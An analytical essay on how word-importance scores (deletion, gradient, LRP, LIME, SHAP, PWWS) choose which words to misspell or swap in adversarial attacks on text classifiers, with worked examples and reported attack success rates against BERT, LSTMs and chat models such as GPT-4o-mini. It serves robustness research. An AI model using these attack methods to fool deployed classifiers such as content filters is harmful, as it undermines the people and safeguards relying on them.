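LRPTricker ranks the words of a text by relevance, then introduces typing errors into the top words. Xu and Du report that these very small changes significantly reduce the performance of text classifiers. Their abstract includes no figures and doesn't identify the classifiers, datasets or competing attacks, so it supports the claim that LRP helped but not an estimate of how much. LRPTricker is easy to confuse with Xu and Du's attack in *TextTricker* (2020), which uses the loss or the gradient instead of relevance.

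Arras and colleagues brought LRP from images to text in 2016, according to *FIND* (2020), a paper on debugging text classifiers. Xu and Du later used it for attacks, though summaries sometimes credit them with bringing it to text.

LRP could replace the gradients that an older attack used to choose words. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, attacked a character-level network that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. They took the 50 characters with the largest gradients in a text, kept the words that contained at least three of them, and joined neighbouring words into phrases. Changing "film" to "flim" in one such phrase changed the label from "film" (99.6% confidence) to "company" (99.0%).

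The gradient also helped them judge the typing error itself, because they could check that "flim" moved the characters in the direction that raises the loss. Relevance scores don't give that direction, so an attacker who ranks words by LRP has to choose the misspelling some other way.

For typing errors, the replacement score is a strong alternative to LRP. For a word-based classifier, this score equals the drop in F caused by the first misspelling, while LRP estimates a word's importance from the intact text. An attacker who has the weights can compute both without a query limit, so the advantage of LRP's single backward pass is that it saves computation. This matters for long texts and large models but does not improve the ranking.

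Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*, did measure LRP as a word-selection step. They trained a convolutional network to sort complaints about financial products into four categories. They then replaced the top-ranked words with near neighbours in GloVe, a public set of word vectors, without checking whether the meaning survived. The network's accuracy on 2,147 test complaints was 87% before the attack. Tf-idf, one of the baselines, ranks words by how frequent they are in the text and how rare elsewhere, and ignores the classifier:

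| Share of words altered | Gradient | LRP | Tf-idf | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% | 73% | 85% | 86% |
| 20% | 72% | 71% | 83% | 83% |
| 30% | 68% | 72% | 82% | 82% |

LRP is clearly better than a ranking that ignores the classifier, but no better than the gradient. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, LRP beat the squared gradient, and the gradient did badly in DeepWordBug. The kind of alteration may explain the difference. Arras and colleagues deleted words and Gao and colleagues misspelled them, and both are large changes to the input. Singh and colleagues made smaller changes by moving each word to a nearby vector, and their network's training had started from the same GloVe vectors. A derivative predicts the effects of small changes better than those of large ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying only the kind of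 alteration.

### Ranking words on a substitute model

An attacker who sees only the target classifier's outputs cannot run LRP on it, but can train a substitute model on similar texts and run LRP on that model to rank the words. The ranking then requires no queries to the target, so the attacker sends it only altered texts.

Ranking words without querying the target model would save some attacks many more queries than others. TextFooler used 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, but only about 216 of them were for scoring words, so it would save at most 19%. DeepWordBug queries the model only to score words, so it would save nearly all of its queries.

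The ranking carries over only if both classifiers rely on the same words, and they may not do so even when they agree on labels. Suppose the attacker's substitute is identical to the made-up classifier except that it gives "good" a praise value of 4 instead of 2. For "good plot superb cast dull ending" and every version of it with words missing, the two classifiers give the same label or both give a tie. Yet LRP assigns 4 to "good" and 0 to "superb" on the substitute, and 0 to "good" and 3 to "superb" on the target. An attacker who compared only labels on these texts would find no disagreement, and would still start with "good" instead of "superb".

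Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, provide indirect evidence about which differences matter. They built adversarial texts against one model and submitted them to others, using 63 models in all. As a baseline, they measured how well texts transfer between two copies of the same model with different random starting weights. On AG's News, under a synonym-swap attack called PWWS, the transfer rate fell below that baseline by these amounts when one factor differed:

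- 28.6 points for the way the model splits text into characters, subwords or words
- 19.7 points for the architecture
- 8.5 points for the word vectors
- 6.6 points for the number of layers

A substitute should probably split text as the target does and use the same type of network, but an attacker often knows neither. Texts built against LSTMs fooled BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, while texts built against BERT-family models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. BERT-family models may be harder to fool, so this difference doesn't establish that they are better substitutes.

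Yuan and colleagues also observed that BERT-family models spread their attention over more words, whereas the other models often depend on a few keywords. This is a reason to doubt that an LSTM's word ranking will work well on BERT, since the LSTM's keywords may account for only part of BERT's decision.

These transfer rates probably understate how well rankings carry over. They measure how often the target model misclassifies finished texts whose synonyms were chosen without using it. An attacker who transfers only the ranking can still test each substitution on the target, so the ranking only has to put roughly the right words near the top.

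Adversarial texts built against several models at once transferred much better than those built against one. An attacker could try the same with rankings by averaging the word importance scores from several substitute models.

The substitute can also be a model that isn't a copy of the target. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) takes its word scores from a separate pretrained network with an attention layer, which scores all the words in one pass and avoids the strange texts that deletion produces. But attention weights may not reflect importance well. In the masking tests of You and colleagues, attention rollout gave a far weaker ranking than LRP, even on the model that the weights came from.

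### How LIME and SHAP score words

Some explanation methods need only outputs, so an attacker can apply them to the target directly. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, queries the classifier on many versions of the text with random words missing. It then fits a linear model that predicts F from which words are present, and each word's coefficient is its score. *NaturalAdversaries* (2022), which uses LIME to find the words that matter to a classifier, gives the quantity that the linear model g minimises. In the notation used here, it is

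Σ π(x̃) × (F(x̃) − g(x̃))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the versions x̃. The weight π(x̃) is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models.

The six-word example has 64 versions, counting the full text and the empty one. If LIME uses all of them, weights them equally and applies no penalty, a word's coefficient is the average F with the word minus the average F without it. "Superb" scores 0.321, "good" 0.211 and "dull" −0.131, and the other words score 0. LIME therefore gives the top two ranks to the words that the attacker has to misspell, because "good" matters in the half of the versions that lack "superb". The same calculation on the substitute from the previous section gives 0.317 for "good" and 0.266 for "superb". The top two words are the same in reverse order, which is enough for this attack.

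LIME's weights can undo this advantage. If only the original text and the versions with one word missing carry weight, the linear model fits them all exactly and each coefficient equals the word's deletion score, so "good" scores 0 again. Two attackers who both use LIME may therefore rank words quite differently, depending on how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original.

SHAP averages a word's marginal contribution over the orders in which the words could be added to the text. Like LIME, it is an additive method that approximates the output as a constant plus a score for each word present. Both methods have to sample in practice, because keeping or removing each word of a 200-word text gives 2^200 versions.

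Sampling uses queries and makes the scores noisy. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that LIME's word rankings are unstable. It also describes an attack on the explanation itself, which rewords a text so that LIME ranks its words differently. In one tweet, this moved "thinking" from fifth place to first. On two of the paper's measures, the attack's effect exceeded LIME's inherent instability by 128% and 101% on average. These results suggest that a LIME ranking computed on the original text, like a deletion ranking, may be out of date after the first few substitutions in an attack on the classifier.

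### Attacks built on LIME and SHAP

In *Additive Feature Attribution Explainable Methods to Craft Adversarial Attacks for Text Classification*, Chai, Liang and colleagues (2023) use LIME or SHAP in place of the older scores. They argue that gradient-based scores have trouble capturing a word's direction (whether it supports or opposes the prediction), and that the words' effects overlap in deletion-based scores. Both problems appear in the made-up classifier, where the squared gradient gives "superb" and "dull" the same score and the deletion score for "good" is 0.

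Xu and Du tested their attack, XATA, on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and on three datasets where the model predicts a number instead of a label, such as how hard a text is to read. XATA outperformed gradient-based and deletion-based attacks on both kinds of task. Their abstract gives no success rates or query counts. The query counts matter because, if XATA used several hundred queries to score a text and the deletion attacks used one per word, part of its lead may come from the extra queries.

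Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, avoid scoring each new text. They compute SHAP scores on a small separate set, 100 news articles from AG's News or 40 Polish Wikipedia articles, and average them into one ranking for each label. To push a text from label A to label B, they rank each word by

SHAP score for A − SHAP score for B.

"State" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.040. Replacing it with "commonwealth" in an article about school funding changed GPT-4o-mini's label from world news to business.

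GPT-4o-mini is a chat model, so they had to obtain probabilities from it indirectly. The prompt asked for a single digit that stood for a label, and the service returned log probabilities for its output tokens, which they converted to probabilities. They kept the prompt fixed and altered only the text. OpenChat, an open chat model, received similar prompts, while BERT was fine-tuned for the task in the usual way. The attack replaced important words with synonyms or randomly deleted letters from them, and the altered text had to stay at least 95% similar to the original by a sentence-embedding model. These are the success rates on new texts when any wrong label counts:

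| Dataset and alteration | BERT | OpenChat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, synonyms | 2.27% | 7.44% | 7.65% |
| AG's News, deleted letters | 2.99% | 7.85% | 7.69% |
| Polish Wikipedia, synonyms | 1.68% | 0.00% | 0.28% |
| Polish Wikipedia, deleted letters | 10.89% | 0.28% | 0.84% |

The rates are low compared with that of TextFooler, which changed BERT's label on about 87% of the AG's News articles that BERT had classified correctly, though TextFooler ranked the words of each article separately and queried the target with every candidate. The strict similarity limit and the shared ranking probably each account for some of the gap. A shared ranking loses information about how a word is used in a particular sentence. For example, the average score of "bonehead" over many reviews would be a poor guide to its role in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer."

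Subtracting the score for the desired label helped most against BERT. With synonym substitutions on AG's News, an average of 2.34% of texts moved to the chosen label, compared with 0.74% under the ordinary ranking. The rates for the two chat models changed little, from 2.52% to 3.04% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.65% to 2.61% for OpenChat. Gniewkowski and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are more effective than untargeted ones, but their figures barely support this for models other than BERT. Both chat models predate 2025, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

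They also write that a brute-force search can produce up to 500 times as many candidates to test, while their attack achieves similar success with far fewer queries. This saving is the main appeal of a shared ranking. *Targeting the Most Important Words* also reduces queries, using a ranking that does not require analysing each new text. It reports performance equal to that of earlier attacks on sentiment classification and much better performance on a task with 20 labels.

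Much less evidence supports using LIME on substitute models. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, Chiramal and Soh (2025) use LIME to find the most important word, replace it with WordNet synonyms, and send an altered text to the target model if it fools at least half of a group of substitute transformers.

Most of their evidence comes from one text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." They tried twelve replacements for "Poor". Eleven fooled BERT, four fooled a model called Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. One replacement that fooled a model only changed "Poor" to "poor", which suggests that the classifiers were easy to fool on this text regardless of how the words were ranked.

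To show that the attack transfers between models, Chiramal and Soh took the version with "short stability", which had fooled two of three substitutes, and found that it also fooled RoBERTa, Funnel and XLM-RoBERTa. But RoBERTa and Funnel had already appeared in the test of all twelve versions. If it was the same RoBERTa, "short" was the only replacement that fooled it, although "hapless" and "inadequate" had passed the same test on the substitutes. The paper also does not compare LIME with a random choice of word. It shows that such an attack can work but gives very little evidence of how often it does.

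### Does a more faithful explanation give a better attack?

An explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what the classifier uses. A more faithful ranking should help an attacker, and one result from Singh and colleagues supports this. They also attacked a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word. They could score a word by giving the classifier that word alone, which essentially reveals its weight. Altering 30% of the words by this ranking lowered accuracy from 88% to 62%. LIME's ranking lowered it to 82%, and random choice to 86%.

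LIME should do well on a linear model because the model it fits is also linear. Its poor result probably comes from too few samples or from its settings. With the convolutional network, LIME came closer to the other methods, but the network's accuracy rose from 71% to 75% when the share of altered words went from 20% to 30%. Singh and colleagues suspect that LIME ranks words inaccurately below the top of its list. Some of the additional words may also have counted against the correct label, so that altering them helped the network.

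An explanation method that is more faithful in principle may not be so when queries are limited. *LimeAttack* reports that LIME, SHAP and decision trees were about equally effective when the attacker could make very few queries, and that the more advanced methods did better only with many samples. *NaturalAdversaries* also tried SHAP early on and found it less promising than LIME, but gives no figures.

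Even a faithful word ranking can misdirect a word-swap attack. LRP, LIME and SHAP score a word's contribution to the current prediction, but the attacker needs to know how the prediction changes when a synonym replaces the word. If a classifier depends heavily on "superb" but responds to "excellent" the same way, a perfectly faithful ranking would still put "superb" first. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* addresses this by combining the attention score with an estimate of how much replacing the word with a similar one changes the target's prediction, so a word needs both importance and a damaging substitute to rank at the top.

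## What each score measures and why they disagree

For "good plot superb cast dull ending", the head score ranks "good" first, the deletion score and LRP rank "superb" first, and the squared gradient ties "superb" with "dull". All of these calculations are correct. They disagree because they measure different things:

- The deletion score measures whether the prediction depends on a word when all the other words are present.
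- The head and tail scores measure what a word adds to the words before it or after it.
- LRP measures a word's share of the output.
- The gradient score measures how the output responds to a very small change in the word's vector.

LRP and the squared gradient are easy to confuse because both take one backward pass. Arras and colleagues point out that LRP relevances add up to the output, whereas squared gradients add up to the squared length of the gradient, which has no direct relation to the amount of evidence for a label. In the example, both totals happen to be 2. If "superb" had a praise value of 6 instead of 3, z and the total relevance would both rise from 2 to 5, but the squared gradients would still add up to 2.

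Explanation methods often disagree on real models too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). They trace such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a word to be absent or what quantity a backward pass conserves. They think that asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which properties one prefers. That seems right for explanations in general, but an attacker has a definite goal, and some rankings serve it better than others.

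### One frame for most of the scores

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to measure, and how to combine the results into one score per feature. Two word rankings can match on the first two choices and differ only in how they combine the results.

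To see how, start with an empty text and put the words back one at a time, each in its original place. Every word changes F by its marginal contribution, which depends on the words already there. "Plot", "cast" and "ending" never change F, so only the order of the other three words matters:

| Order in which the words return | good | superb | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, superb, dull | 0.381 | 0.072 | −0.072 |
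| good, dull, superb | 0.381 | 0.150 | −0.150 |
| superb, good, dull | 0 | 0.453 | −0.072 |
| superb, dull, good | 0 | 0.453 | −0.072 |
| dull, good, superb | 0.462 | 0.150 | −0.231 |
| dull, superb, good | 0 | 0.612 | −0.231 |
| Average | 0.204 | 0.315 | −0.138 |

The top row, where the words are added back in reading order, gives the head scores. The row for "dull, superb, good", where they are added back starting from the end, gives the tail scores. A word's deletion score is its marginal contribution when it is added back last, which is 0 for "good", 0.150 for "superb" and −0.072 for "dull".

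The averages are the Shapley values. Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, and SHAP applies it to the inputs of a model. For a text of n words, the formula is

Shapley value of word i = (1/n) × Σ [F(S with word i) − F(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where S runs over all sets of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the marginal contributions within each size, then averages over the sizes. Leaving out the three words with no effect, "good" adds 0.381 to an empty text, an average of 0.231 to one other word, and 0 to both, so its Shapley value is (0.381 + 0.231 + 0)/3 = 0.204.

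*Explaining by Removing* (2020), the extended version of the paper by Covert and colleagues, lists the properties that single out the Shapley value. Among them, the values add up to F(full text) − F(empty text), two words with the same marginal contributions everywhere get the same value, and a word that never changes F gets 0. Deletion scores lack only the first property. Head scores have the first but can violate the second. If "great", also worth 3, replaces "good", the head score gives 0.453 to "great" and 0 to "superb", though the two words have the same marginal contributions.

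Calculating the Shapley value exactly takes a lot of computation, but the combined score can serve as a rough substitute. With λ = 1, half the combined score is the average of a word's contributions in two of the orders, reading order and its reverse. That gives 0.190 for "good", 0.342 for "superb" and −0.152 for "dull", which is close to the Shapley values. The match is exact for a two-word text such as "not bad", which has no other orders, and the Shapley values there are 0.381 for "not" and 0 for "bad". On a long text, two orders are a very small sample. Gao and colleagues did not derive their score this way.

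LIME fits the same frame through its weights. Equal weights give what game theorists call the Banzhaf value, which averages over all sets of other words rather than all orders. To get the Shapley value instead, a version that keeps k of the n words needs the weight

(n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k)).

For six words, the weight is 1/6 when one or five words remain and 1/36 when three remain. It is infinite for the full and the empty text, so the linear model has to match F exactly on both. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* tests LIME and single-word masking as ways to rank words for one attack, so it compares an average over many partial texts with a single marginal contribution per word.

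Two methods can also use the same order but define removal differently. Sarpong and Commey contrast replacing a word with a fixed reference, such as a mask token, with averaging over likely replacements given the remaining words, as Kim and colleagues do. A common version of the first approach draws reference values at random from the data. Sarpong and Commey note that this version matches the second approach only when the features are independent of one another, which words in a sentence are not.

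### Why temporal scores add up and deletion scores need not

Let Fᵢ be F on the first i words, so F₀ is F on the empty text and Fₙ is F on the full text. The head score of word i is Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁, and the head scores add up to

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) = Fₙ − F₀.

Every term except Fₙ and F₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The tail scores cancel in the same way from the other end. In the example, both sums are 0.881 − 0.5 = 0.381. The terms cancel for any order of adding words, so the result also holds for the average over all orders.

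Deletion scores do not form such a chain. Each one starts again from the full text, so their sum is

n × F(x) − Σ F(x without word i),

and nothing has to cancel. For the example it is 0.150 + 0 − 0.072 = 0.078, far below 0.381 because of redundancy. For "not bad" it is 1.14, far above 0.381 because of the negation. If F were simply a constant plus a fixed amount for each word, every order would give the same marginal contributions, and the deletion, head, tail and Shapley scores would all agree.

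An attacker could use one extra query, on the empty text, to check whether the deletion scores add up to roughly the right total. A large gap suggests that single deletions are misleading on this text, but a small gap is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because overlap in one part of the text can offset negation in another.

### All the scores on one text

The table gives every score for "good plot superb cast dull ending". "Plot", "cast" and "ending" score 0 throughout. LRP and the squared gradient use z, and the other scores use F. The sums come from unrounded scores.

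| Score | good | superb | dull | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement or deletion | 0 | 0.150 | −0.072 | 0.078 |
| Word on its own | 0.381 | 0.453 | −0.231 | 0.602 |
| Head | 0.381 | 0.072 | −0.072 | 0.381 |
| Tail | 0 | 0.612 | −0.231 | 0.381 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 0.381 | 0.684 | −0.303 | 0.762 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.211 | 0.321 | −0.131 | 0.401 |
| Shapley | 0.204 | 0.315 | −0.138 | 0.381 |
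| LRP | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Squared gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker has to misspell "good" and "superb". The head, combined, LIME and Shapley scores rank those two words highest, as does scoring each word on its own. The deletion score, the tail score and LRP leave "good" tied with the three words that have no effect.

LRP and the Shapley value both divide a total, but in different ways. If the Shapley value is calculated on z instead of F, it gives 2 to "superb", 1 to "good" and −1 to "dull". These add up to 2, as the LRP relevances do. Unlike LRP, the Shapley value gives "good" some credit, because "good" would have supplied the praise filter's maximum if "superb" had been missing.

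### Importance to the prediction and usefulness to an attacker

A word-swap attack also needs an effective substitute, which even a decisive word may not have.

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, builds the substitute into the ranking. For each word it does the following:

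1. It collects synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. For a name, it adds the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts with the correct label.
2. It tries every candidate in the original text and keeps the one that lowers F the most. Let ΔPᵢ be the fall in F with this best substitute.
3. It computes the word's saliency Sᵢ, which is the replacement score with the unknown token.

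The word's final score is

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ × e^(Sᵢ) / Σ e^(Sₖ),

where the sum runs over all the words in the text. The fraction is the word's weight, a softmax of the saliencies. The attack sorts the words by H and swaps in the best substitutes in that order until the label changes, skipping words that have no candidates.

Suppose the best substitutes in the example are "excellent" for "superb", with a praise value of 2.8, "decent" for "good", with a praise value of 1, and "dreary" for "dull", with a blame value of 4:

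| Word | Saliency | Weight | Best substitute | ΔP | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.072 | 0.153 | dreary | 0.612 | 0.093 |
| superb | 0.150 | 0.191 | excellent | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| good | 0 | 0.164 | decent | 0 | 0 |

PWWS first replaces "dull" with "dreary". The result, "good plot superb cast dreary ending", has z = 3 − 4 = −1, so one swap changes the label. Every signed score in the previous table ranks "dull" last because the word already counts against the positive label. An attacker who deletes or misspells words should therefore keep "dull", but one who swaps words can replace it with a word that counts more strongly against the label.

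In this example, the order comes mostly from ΔP because the largest saliency weight is only 1.25 times the smallest. Saliencies lie between −1 and 1, so this ratio can be at most e², or about 7.4. Ren and colleagues found that PWWS beat ranking by saliency alone in all six of their tests, but they did not compare it with ranking by ΔP alone. Their results therefore support using the substitutes to rank words but don't show whether the saliency adds anything.

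PWWS needs more queries to do this. With T candidates per word, it makes 1 + n + nT queries before it changes any of the text, whereas TextFooler tests synonyms as it goes and can stop early. PWWS also doesn't solve the redundancy problem, because "good" has a ΔP of 0 as long as "superb" is in the text.

A ranking computed on the original text may also become outdated during an attack, because the classifier may start to rely on other words as the text changes. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, built a sentiment model that first selects 20% of the words and then classifies the text from those words alone. They used TextFooler to look for synonym swaps that kept the predicted label but changed the selection. When 10% of the words were swapped, the old and new selections had no words in common for 31.8% of sentences. When 20% were swapped, this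 rose to 50.5%. An ordinary attack would probably change the selection less, because it does not search for this effect.

### The circularity objection

Researchers often test a word ranking by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how far F falls. The objection to this test goes step by step:

1. Nobody can observe a network's actual reasoning, so a ranking needs an indirect test.
2. The usual test removes or replaces the top-ranked words and measures the fall in F.
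3. That fall is itself an importance score for those words. If the test deletes a single word, it is exactly the deletion score.
4. The test therefore measures how well a ranking agrees with another importance score.
5. A ranking computed in a similar way will do well, even if it reflects the network's reasoning no better than its rivals.

Comparing a ranking with the words that people mark as important is not a reliable check, because the model may not need those words. When Ju and colleagues blanked out the questions in a reading-comprehension test, BERT still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time. A ranking that matched human judgement would have put weight on question words that BERT often did not need.

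They also show that the way a test alters words can decide which method wins. On movie-review sentences, they compared the deletion score, the averaging method of Kim and colleagues, and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by padding out the rest of the sentence. Higher numbers are better:

| What the test does | Deletion score | Averaging | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
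| Replaces them with likely words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads out the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method does best on the test that most resembles it. Averaging leads narrowly on the second test, but its lead is clearer on a related measure of the same sentences.

Unnatural inputs make the circularity worse. Hase and colleagues point out that removing words creates such inputs both when computing a score and when judging it. The deletion test can therefore confirm a word's high rank when the word ranks high only because the text looks strange without it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such tests may also be unfair to some methods because they remove different amounts of information for different methods, and it corrects for the expected loss.

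*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) makes the circularity precise by stating that the deletion score achieves the best possible result on two common tests. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label, and the other correlates the scores with the effects of deleting each word separately. The claim about the first test holds with two labels but can fail with three. In the earlier three-label example, the deletion score ranked word B first, but only deleting word A changed the label.

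Their experiments also supply a reply. The guarantee covers tests that remove one word at a time, and the deletion score loses its advantage when words come out cumulatively. They tested RoBERTa on movie-review sentences averaging 19 words:

| Ranking | Label changes when the top word is removed | Share of words removed before the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% |
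| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% |

LRP never alters the text, yet it beat the deletion score in the cumulative masking tests of You and colleagues. So although resembling the test helps a score, it does not fully determine how well the score does. LIME and SHAP are less clear evidence of this because they also remove words, and so still resemble the test.

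Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts such a test would not search directly for the ranking that does best on it. They build the ranking one word at a time and keep the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. This beats LIME on the cumulative tests, and the label changes after 25.2% of the words are removed. Keeping only one partial ranking still beats LIME on the measure they optimise and runs more than ten times as fast. This faster version is close to rescoring the remaining words after every removal, so its result is also evidence for rescoring during an attack. It would need up to about 380 queries for a 19-word sentence.

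A test that involves no deletion would avoid the circularity. Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to reviews, planted words as clues to the new labels, and retrained the network. A good ranking should put the planted words at the top. With a single planted word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", the deletion score and LIME always found it. When the clues were common words and punctuation spread through the text, 40% of the deletion score's top words were clues, compared with 50% for the gradient, 65% for SHAP and 27% for a random order. This fits the idea that single deletions miss evidence that many words share. However, the network may have learned to use only some of the clues, in which case a correct ranking would also score poorly.

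Circularity undermines the claim that a ranking reveals the network's reasoning, but it matters less to an attacker, who only wants the label to change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. Two of the tests they discuss are sufficiency, which keeps only the selected words and checks whether F stays high, and comprehensiveness, which removes them and checks whether F falls. In the example, the attacker can change the label with "good" and "superb" but not with "superb" and "plot". Sufficiency does not distinguish the two pairs, since F is 0.953 in both cases, but comprehensiveness gives 0.612 for the first pair and 0.150 for the second.

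Even comprehensiveness is the right test only for an attack that removes words or turns them into unknown tokens. An attacker who swaps in synonyms should compare rankings by running the attack with those synonyms, because the results of Ju and colleagues give little reason to expect the same ranking to do best on both tests.

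## Experiments that compare the rankings

An attacker can find out which ranking works best by running the same attack with each one and counting how often the label changes. Two studies did this for word-swap attacks on BERT, and their results seem to contradict each other. The attack mostly fails without a ranking in one study, while a random order often works nearly as well as a ranking in the other.

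### Random order with a limit on altered words

Jin and colleagues removed the ranking from TextFooler and altered randomly chosen words instead. They chose synonyms as before and kept the share of altered words the same:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After attack, ranked | After attack, random | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
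| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

The ranked attack changed the label of 87% of the movie-review sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and the random attack changed 21%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the attack is ineffective without the ranking.

However, the design favours the ranking. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so it alters roughly as many words as it needs. A random order counts as a failure if it needs even one word more than that. In movie-review sentences, which average 20 words, the limit is about three words.

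The random attack may also have wasted some of its changes on stop words. Jin and colleagues describe the stop-word filter as part of the ranking step, and they don't say whether they kept the filter when they removed that step.

### The same substitutes for every ranking

Yoo and colleagues set no limit on the number of altered words. They point out that new attacks often change the search method and the permitted substitutes together, so a higher success rate may come from looser rules instead of a better search. They therefore compared all the methods under each of three sets of rules:

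- **Word vectors:** the substitutes are a word's nearest neighbours among vectors tuned for synonyms. Both the word similarity and BERTScore, which compares whole texts using BERT's word vectors, must be at least 0.9.
- **HowNet:** the substitutes come from a database that describes words by small units of meaning. BERTScore must be at least 0.9, but there is no limit on word similarity.
- **WordNet:** the substitutes are synonyms from WordNet, and the similarity between sentence vectors must be at least 0.9.

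Substitutes also had to have the same part of speech as the original word. The attacks did not change stop words and changed any other word at most once. They targeted BERT on Yelp reviews, movie-review sentences and SNLI, and an LSTM on the first two datasets. These five pairs of model and dataset gave 15 settings in all.

The table shows two of the settings for BERT. Queries are averages per successful attack, and the share of altered words covers only texts on which every method succeeded. The last two rows are searches that do without a fixed ranking:

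| Method | Yelp, HowNet: success | Queries | Words altered | Movie reviews, word vectors: success | Queries | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 92.3% | 344 | 4.7% | 17.8% | 28 | 9.4% |
| Deletion score | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 17.0% | 29 | 9.6% |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% | 21.0% | 41 | 7.4% |
| Gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% | 19.8% | 14 | 8.6% |
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 17.6% | 12 | 10.1% |
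| Greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% | 20.6% | 35 | 7.3% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.4% | 21.8% | 175 | 7.2% |

The replacement score beat random order in all 15 settings, by an average of 4.1 points, but in half of the settings its lead was below 2 points. Most of the advantage came from HowNet, where the lead averaged 9.4 points, compared with 1.4 under the other two sets of rules.

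The replacement and deletion scores never differed by more than 1.6 points. This supports the reply on TextFooler's GitHub page that the choice makes little difference, at least for BERT and an LSTM.

PWWS, which also takes each word's best substitute into account, beat the replacement score in all 15 settings. The largest gap was on movie reviews with HowNet substitutes, where PWWS fooled BERT on 73.6% of texts and the replacement score fooled it on 53.6%. PWWS used 205 queries there, compared with 58 for the replacement score.

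The gradient results are the least consistent. On SNLI with HowNet substitutes, attacks succeeded on 68.4% of texts with the gradient ranking and 82.6% with random order. Under the other two sets of rules, the gradient ranking was slightly better than random on SNLI. This suggests that the reversal comes from how the ranking interacts with the HowNet substitutes, but Yoo and colleagues do not investigate it.

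In their table, the replacement score did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of the 15 settings, and the deletion score did so in 9. They report 12 for both scores and call them excellent black-box substitutes for the gradient. Both are still good substitutes, since the deletion score was less than 1 point behind in four of the six settings where it did worse.

### Why the two studies disagree

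The made-up classifier shows how much a limit on altered words matters. Suppose an attacker misspells the words of "good plot superb cast dull ending" in random order. The attacker skips "dull", because misspelling it raises F, and keeps every other change. The label changes once both "good" and "superb" are misspelled:

- With no limit, the attack always succeeds, after an average of 4 altered words.
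- With a limit of 2 words, which is all a good ranking needs, it succeeds 1 time in 10.

Jin and colleagues measured something close to the second case, and Yoo and colleagues measured something close to the first. Their results are compatible because a ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attacker has to alter, and how much that raises the success rate depends on how many the attacker is allowed to alter.

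The figures for altered words fit this explanation. Attacks that ranked words by the replacement score altered fewer words than attacks that used random order in all nine BERT settings. For a Yelp review of 150 words, the HowNet figures in the table correspond to about 7 altered words with the replacement score and 11 with random order. The texts altered using the replacement score also read more naturally. Their perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well, rose by 42%, compared with 75% under random order.

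Word order in the ranking can still affect success when the attacker is allowed to try every word, because each swap uses up some of the permitted change in meaning. An attacker who starts with unimportant words may have no valid substitutes left when they reach the decisive word. This may be why the ranking helped most with HowNet, where a single swap can change the meaning more.

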